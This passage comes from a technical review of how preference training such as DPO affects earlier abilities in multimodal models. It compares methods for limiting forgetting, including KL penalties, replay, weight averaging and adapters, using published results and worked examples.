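MPO improved reasoning, general visual ability and resistance to hallucination together. The 76-billion-parameter version also improved on all nine visual benchmarks that Wang and colleagues report. The 8-billion-parameter model made an even larger gain on M3CoT, a science and reasoning test, rising from 59.3 to 79.2. That gain is weaker evidence of improvement on new tasks because the preference data included M3CoT questions.

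The text-only scores are a better test of transfer, since every question in the preference set included an image. The average rose by 0.9 points, but six scores went up, six went down and one stayed the same. Most of the average gain came from a set of university-level science problems (15.6 to 20.8) and from following instructions (52.3 to 56.4). The largest loss was on the knowledge test MMLU, from 73.2 to 71.0. Broad visual preference training evidently doesn't have to damage other abilities much, though it can still change them.

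MPO's success is partly due to SFT. When InternVL2 was trained with DPO alone, it did little or no better reasoning step by step than answering directly, and large-scale DPO training could make its answers repetitive. Adding SFT on the preferred answers solved this. The wide range of subjects in the data may also have protected the model, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare the data with a narrower set of the same size.

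### What a test of emergent abilities would need

Preference training appears to reduce the variety of answers in text-only models. For multimodal models, the evidence on variety comes mainly from studies of training with verifiable rewards. Kim, Lee and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured the quality of answers but not how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ. There is some direct evidence that preference training can worsen performance on tasks outside the preference set. For example, LLaVA-1.5-13B lost 14 points on SEED-Bench after DPO. InternVL's results show that such losses depend on the data and the method.

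These two papers don't test emergent abilities such as story writing or learning from examples in the prompt. InternVL's text-only tests come closest, because they cover skills that the preference data left out. But its language model had almost certainly been trained on mathematics, coding and general knowledge in earlier stages, so these skills aren't emergent in the sense used here.

Tests without images could also miss damage that appears when a picture is present. In February 2026, Gulati and Raval reported in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* that they had fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on a narrow set of harmful data and tested it on unrelated tasks. The rate of harmful behaviour was about 71% in tests with images and 41% in text-only tests. This shows that text-only tests can badly underestimate a change in a multimodal model. It doesn't show that preference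 pairs have such an effect, because the study didn't use preference training and its data were deliberately harmful.

Researchers could test story writing before and after preference training with two prompts, one that leaves the form open and one that asks for a story. If stories disappear only from answers to the open prompt, training has changed the model's default form of answer. Judges would also need to check that the stories fit the picture, without counting every invented detail as a hallucination.

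A useful measure of learning from examples is how much the examples improve accuracy. Suppose a model reads 40% of unusual receipts correctly without examples and 65% with four. After preference training, it reads 55% correctly without examples and 60% with four. A benchmark without examples would show a gain of 15 points, although the benefit of the examples has fallen from 25 points to 5. Repeating the test after SFT on the preferred answers would show whether the preferences caused this loss or whether any further training on that data would have caused it too.

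## Methods for keeping earlier abilities

Choosing preference pairs carefully and training on the model's own answers both reduce forgetting, but neither directly protects a particular ability. Developers can also penalise changes to the model, repeat earlier training data, limit which weights can change, or undo part of the training afterwards. Each method protects something different, and researchers have tested several of them only on text.

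### A stronger KL penalty

In both RLHF and DPO, $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference model. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.5 higher. At the optimum, the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer are $e^{0.5/\beta}$ to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are 148 to 1, so the model gives that answer 99% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ they are 2.7 to 1, or 73% of the time. A higher $\beta$ therefore preserves more of the old behaviour but limits how much new behaviour the model learns. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* adds that a model held close to its starting point explores less, so it may never find the answers with the highest rewards.

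In *φ-DPO*, Truong, Tran and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in a multimodal model. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on remote sensing, medicine, driving, science and finance, one after another. Their loss was a variant of DPO, and the reference model at each step was the model already trained on the previous subject.

| $\beta$ | Accuracy just after learning each subject | Accuracy after all five | Loss on the first four |
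|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75.4% | 73.3% | 2.7 points |
| 0.05 | 75.3% | 73.9% | 1.7 points |
| 0.1 | 74.3% | 74.0% | 0.4 points |
| 0.5 | 72.1% | 71.9% | 0.3 points |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 prevented most of the forgetting and reduced learning by about 1 point. Raising it to 0.5 reduced learning by another 2 points and prevented almost no additional forgetting.

Text-only results are less encouraging. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that a stronger penalty only partly reduced forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. With a penalty below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached the highest reward it could otherwise have achieved.

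The penalty is limited because it applies only to the questions used in preference training. If those questions all ask for image descriptions, an update that also damages the model's French adds nothing to the penalty, unless the damage shows up in the descriptions too. A developer could extend the protection by adding a second term,

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

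where $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{old}}$ is a set of questions about older skills. This needs no correct answers, because the frozen model supplies the target probabilities, but someone still has to decide which skills to include.

### Replaying earlier data

Replay mixes examples from earlier stages into the new training. The best-known case is InstructGPT, a text-only model that OpenAI described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). RLHF had lowered its scores on reading comprehension and translation, so its developers added a pretraining term to the objective:

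$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

The first term of the objective is ordinary RLHF. The second rewards the model for predicting passages $z$ from its original pretraining text, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term. Adding it reversed most of the losses in earlier abilities. Raising the KL penalty instead of adding this term lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

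Replay can repair lost abilities as well as limit changes to the model. If an update damages translation and the replayed text contains translations, the next update can repair some of the damage, while the KL penalty can only pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

The weakness of replay is that it covers only a small part of the pretraining data. Lin and colleagues mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, or about 1.6 billion tokens, but this was only 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens their model had been trained on. Replay protected reading comprehension better than weight averaging did, but it did worse on common-sense questions and translation.

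A tenth of LLaVA-1.5's instruction set is only 66,500 examples, so multimodal developers can replay a reasonable sample of the data that taught the model about images. The text that trained the underlying language model is harder to replay because it is much larger and often not public.

In the five-subject test that Truong and colleagues used, replay reduced the forgetting caused by ordinary fine-tuning from 15.0 points to 7.2. In a second test, the model learned to read text, solve mathematics problems, perceive details and operate software, and forgetting was about the same without replay (6.5 points) as with it (6.6). Replay can therefore fail on multimodal tasks, but these runs used SFT, so they don't show how well it works alongside DPO. Phan and colleagues' remedy for reasoning models also relies on replay, with weights that change during training.

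### An SFT term on the preferred answers

InternVL's mixed preference optimisation, which adds an SFT loss on the preferred answers to DPO, minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x).$$

The middle term, binary classifier optimisation (BCO), scores each answer separately instead of comparing the two. With $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ as before, it is

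$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCO}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y^+) - \delta\big) - \log\sigma\big(\delta - r(y^-)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a running average of recent rewards. The term pushes good answers above the average and bad ones below it.

BCO's running average of rewards, $\delta$, weakens the protection it appears to give against the preferred answer losing probability. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, if the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers change by +2 and −3, the rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, with an average of −0.05. If they change by −5 and −10, the rewards are −0.5 and −1.0, with an average of −0.75. Once $\delta$ reaches the average, each reward is 0.25 away from it in both cases. The BCO loss is then 1.15 and the DPO loss 0.47 in both cases, so neither loss penalises the second outcome more, even though the preferred answer has become less likely.

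Only the SFT term differs between the two outcomes. If the preferred answer has 100 tokens, the second outcome raises the SFT loss by $7/100 = 0.07$.

At the start of training, the SFT term pushes up the log-probability of this answer only gently, with a strength of 0.01. The BCO term also adds 0.01, and the DPO term adds 0.04. Cho and colleagues warn that an SFT term can turn DPO into imitation, but they assume a loss summed over all tokens, whereas InternVL averages the loss. For a 5-token answer, however, the SFT push is 0.2, four times the other two combined, so training on short answers is close to plain SFT.

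The SFT term protects the model's ability to produce the preferred answers and to write in their general style. It protects other abilities only if the preferred answers use them. InternVL's preference data covered many subjects, so the term also worked as a kind of replay for those subjects. If the preference set contained only image descriptions, the term would do little to preserve mathematical ability.

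### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging leaves training unchanged and undoes part of it afterwards. If $\theta_0$ are the weights before preference training and $\theta$ the weights after it, the averaged model is

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

A simple calculation shows why a point between the old and new weights can be a good compromise. Suppose $\theta_0$ is the best setting for the old tasks, $\theta$ is the best for the preferences, and performance on each falls with the square of the distance from its best setting. Moving a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$ then causes $\alpha^2$ of the full damage to the old tasks but brings $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the full benefit. Halfway, this gives 25% of the damage and 75% of the benefit. Real networks aren't this regular, but small moves away from $\theta_0$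 often do little damage.

Lin and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B, a text-only model. In each of ten rounds, they had the model write 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, used a reward model to pick the best answer to each, and trained the model on those answers with SFT. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell.

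One study compared several remedies at many strengths, including early stopping, penalties on weight changes, low-rank adapters and distillation from the original model. All of them reduced forgetting but also lowered reward. For a given amount of reward, weight averaging led to less forgetting than nearly all the others. It also beat the KL penalty in separate tests with PPO.

The researchers also averaged only part of the network at a time. Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and performance on the old tasks. They suggest that these layers hold basic features that every task needs, such as word meanings, so combining two versions gives the model more features to rely on. Their proof covers a much simpler classifier, so it makes this explanation plausible but doesn't establish it for language models.

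A refined method uses a different $\alpha$ for the early, middle and late layers. It keeps the average of the three values fixed and chooses the values that make high-reward answers from the fully trained model most likely. The researchers applied it to two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr chat models.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 | Reading comprehension | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
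| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| with averaging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| with averaging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

The gains are small, but they come with no losses. The result is also direct evidence about preference training, because Zephyr-7B-β was trained with DPO.

The best value of $\alpha$ is less clear. Lin and colleagues recommend 0.2 and report that it reduces forgetting without hurting the reward. By their formula, 0.2 keeps only a fifth of the change that preference training made, so it would be surprising if none of the benefit were lost. Developers can try several values, since testing each one requires only an evaluation and no new training.

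Averaging may also work better after some kinds of training than others. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) merged text-only models that had each learned a different task. Merging lowered instruction following by 28.7% after SFT, but by 0.3% after GRPO and 2.5% after PPO. Offline DPO trains on fixed answers, as SFT does, so these results don't show how well DPO-trained models would merge.

### Training on instructions and preferences together

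Developers usually finish SFT before they start preference training. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024), Fernando, Shen and colleagues argue for doing both together. They argue that a KL penalty can't replace joint training because the preference data differ from the SFT data. The paper is a revised version of *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, so the two papers don't count as separate evidence.

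A single weight can illustrate the argument made by Fernando and colleagues. Suppose the SFT loss is the squared distance from 0 and the DPO loss is the squared distance from 2. Training on one loss and then the other, for long enough, ends at the second loss's optimum, where the total loss is 4. Training on both losses together ends at 1, where the total loss is 2. Fernando and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. For some datasets, sequential training stays a fixed distance from the best compromise however long it runs. If training alternates between the two losses, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

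The proof has two limits. It assumes long training, but a developer in the one-weight example could also reach 1 by stopping the second stage early. And it covers DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order for multimodal models.

Adding the DPO and SFT losses at every step would work, but it requires computing both, which took up to 58% longer with Llama-3-8B. Fernando and colleagues therefore use one loss per step. Their first method, ALRIGHT, picks DPO with probability $\lambda$ and SFT otherwise. Their second, MAXRIGHT, picks whichever loss is further from its own best value. Both methods add little to the running time.

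Llama-3-8B was trained on human preference pairs and instructions answered by GPT-4, using three balances between DPO and SFT. The table gives the range of scores across those balances. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to one from the preference dataset.

| Training | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 72.7–73.2 | 57–66% |
| Both losses at every step | 72.3–73.5 | 82–88% |
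| ALRIGHT | 72.7–75.5 | 86–88% |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4–74.2 | 84–87% |

Joint training greatly improved the win rate but changed MMLU by less than 3 points, so the experiment is good evidence that joint training teaches preferences better but weaker evidence that it protects knowledge. For a multimodal model, joint training would mix the original visual instructions with the preference pairs. This is also a form of replay, so it should protect the abilities those instructions cover.

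### Fairness DPO

Truong and colleagues designed Fairness DPO for models that learn one task after another. Each example in a new task becomes a preference pair, with the given answer as the preferred one and a plausible but wrong version, written by a language model, as the rejected one. Human annotators checked the pairs.

Their loss reduces the influence of pairs that the model already gets right. If $p$ is the sigmoid in the DPO loss, they minimise

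$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p, \qquad \gamma = 2,$$

plus an SFT loss on the preferred answer. A pair with $p = 0.5$ keeps a quarter of its DPO loss, while a pair with $p = 0.9$ keeps a hundredth. The purpose is to stop common topics from dominating training, because a model quickly learns to rank pairs on topics it has seen many times.

The table shows results on the five subjects with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Distillation here means an explicit KL penalty that keeps the model close to its previous version on the new data.

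| Method | Just after learning each subject | After all five | Loss on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with adapters | 65.0% | 53.0% | 15.0 points |
| The same with replay | 66.3% | 60.6% | 7.2 points |
| Distillation | 71.4% | 69.2% | 2.7 points |
| MR-LoRA | 69.6% | 69.6% | 0.0 points |
| DPO | 72.8% | 71.7% | 1.3 points |
| Fairness DPO | 74.3% | 74.0% | 0.4 points |

Fairness DPO's final accuracy was 21 points higher than that of plain fine-tuning. About 9 of those points came from learning each subject better initially and 12 from forgetting less. Ordinary DPO accounts for most of the improvement, and the new weighting added 2.3 points.

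The theory behind the method is less convincing than the results. Truong and colleagues argue that a small DPO loss keeps the new model close to the old one, but the loss is 0.69 when the two models are identical and falls only as they move apart. They also prove that a very large $\gamma$ makes common and rare topics contribute equally, but this is mainly because every pair's contribution shrinks towards zero. They acknowledge this problem, and with $\gamma = 5$ the final accuracy fell to 72.2%.

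The results cover only tasks the model learned in the same experiment, so they don't show whether Fairness DPO would protect chat, knowledge or other abilities learned much earlier in training.

### Adapters and frozen parts

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 32, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in $W_0$. This saves a lot of memory, and removing the adapter restores the old model exactly.

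However, an adapter can still cause forgetting while it is in use. Its rank limits how many independent directions the weights can move in, but not how far they move. In Truong and colleagues' comparison, plain fine-tuning with adapters still lost 15 points. Fairness DPO used adapters of the same size, so its better result came from the loss function and the data. In Lin and colleagues' text-only experiments, adapters reduced forgetting but gave a worse trade-off than averaging. Adapters on only some of the layers needed a rank of 512 to learn the preferences reasonably well.

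MR-LoRA protects earlier abilities better by sending questions on different subjects to different adapters. Training on finance then can't overwrite the medical adapter, which explains why almost nothing was lost. However, the system has to identify the subject of each question, and the adapters can't share what they learn.

Freezing the image encoder keeps it unchanged but does not protect the rest of the model. Zhai and colleagues froze LLaVA's encoder in their early study, and the model still forgot how to answer questions outside its new dataset. Freezing would prevent the kind of damage that SFT did to Qwen2-VL's encoder. According to An and colleagues, Qwen2-VL's developers trained the encoder on images and text and then froze it again for chat training. No published experiment appears to compare the same preference training with and without a frozen encoder, so the value of freezing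 at that stage is uncertain.

Developers can also limit preference training to one module. An and colleagues report that Alibaba applied DPO only to the speech-producing part of Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni. This stage leaves the part that processes the input and determines the content of the answer unchanged, so it can't cause forgetting there or improve that content.

### How the methods compare

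| Method | What it holds in place | Extra cost | Tested on multimodal models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | Answers to the training questions | Less learning | Yes, across a sequence of tasks |
| Replay | Skills covered by the replayed data | More computation and access to old data | Yes, with mixed results after SFT |
| SFT term | The preferred answers | Very little | Yes, in InternVL |
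| Weight averaging | Part of every old weight | A stored copy of the old weights and some evaluation | Not by Lin and colleagues |
| Joint training | Skills covered by the instruction data | Very little if the losses alternate | Not by Fernando and colleagues |
| Adapters | The original weights, if the adapter is removed | May limit learning | Yes, and weak on their own |
| Frozen encoder | Image features only | The encoder can't improve | Yes, but not compared in preference training |
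| Fairness DPO | Recently learned tasks | A rejected answer for every example | Yes |

The methods work in different ways, so developers can combine them. Weight averaging is the easiest to add because it needs no change to training. Only replay and joint training continue to train the model on old skills, so they are the natural choice when a developer knows which skills matter. Nobody seems to have compared all of these methods on one multimodal model with the same preference data.

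### What current open models do

Recent open models rely more on the order and mixture of their training stages than on a single protective method. The table covers four models from 2026.

| Model | Training after SFT | Steps that may protect earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) | Preference training on images, then reinforcement learning on text, images, all media and text again | Returns to text; frozen word embeddings |
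| *Apertus 1.5*, 8B | Verifiable rewards on text and images, DPO on text, then self-distillation | Mixed media until the last two stages |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Reinforcement learning, then distillation from several teachers | A frozen copy of the model as one teacher |
| *MMVistaReason* (2026) | Distillation from several teachers | Specialist teachers for different skills |

Nemotron's preference stage uses a form of InternVL's mixed loss and comes before four rounds of reinforcement learning. Its pairs are answers to image questions, labelled by whether they reached the right result. The later round on all media has about 120,000 prompts, of which roughly 32,000 are image tasks carried over from the previous round, which is effectively replay. The developers also freeze the input word embeddings during the text-only rounds so that the model's representations don't drift between stages.

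Nemotron's scores can be compared with those of the text-only model it was built from:

| Text-only test | Original language model | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.1 | 82.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 68.3 | 63.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 78.3 | 77.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 35.9 | 41.0 |

Knowledge stayed almost intact, mathematics and coding got worse, and two other skills improved. The comparison covers all of multimodal training, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the preference stage.

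Distillation from several teachers addresses a related problem. An and colleagues describe a "see-saw" effect, in which reinforcement learning on one skill makes others worse. MiMo-V2.5's developers therefore train separate specialists and then combine them in one model. On-policy distillation then gives each word of the model's own answers a score of

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{student}}}.$$

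If the teacher gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the score is ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.69, and training makes the word more likely. One teacher is a frozen copy of the student, used to restore the student's earlier behaviour on questions where the specialist teachers would make its answers worse. This works like a KL penalty that developers can apply to any question they choose, not just those in a preference set. Adding a reward for correct results lets the student do better than its teachers.

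*MMVistaReason* reports that this kind of distillation improved a 4-billion-parameter model by 4.5 points at locating items on a computer screen and by 3.5 on RealWorldQA, compared with SFT alone. Those are among its largest gains, so they are weak evidence about whether any other skill declined.

Recent language-model recipes also use merging. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports saving 16 versions of the model during post-training, 100 steps apart, and trying many ways of combining them after a DPO-style stage. Averaging versions from the same run can smooth out differences between them, but it protects earlier abilities less than including the weights from before preference training.

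Replay is most visible in the earlier training stages. An and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL's main multimodal pretraining stage used roughly equal amounts of text-only and image-text data. Preference training usually comes long after that stage, so the text-only data used in pretraining can't repair damage that preference training causes.

Anyone can measure such damage directly in Apertus by running the same image and text tests on the versions immediately before and after DPO. Its developers have released the 8-billion-parameter model as it stood after SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO, and at the end of training.
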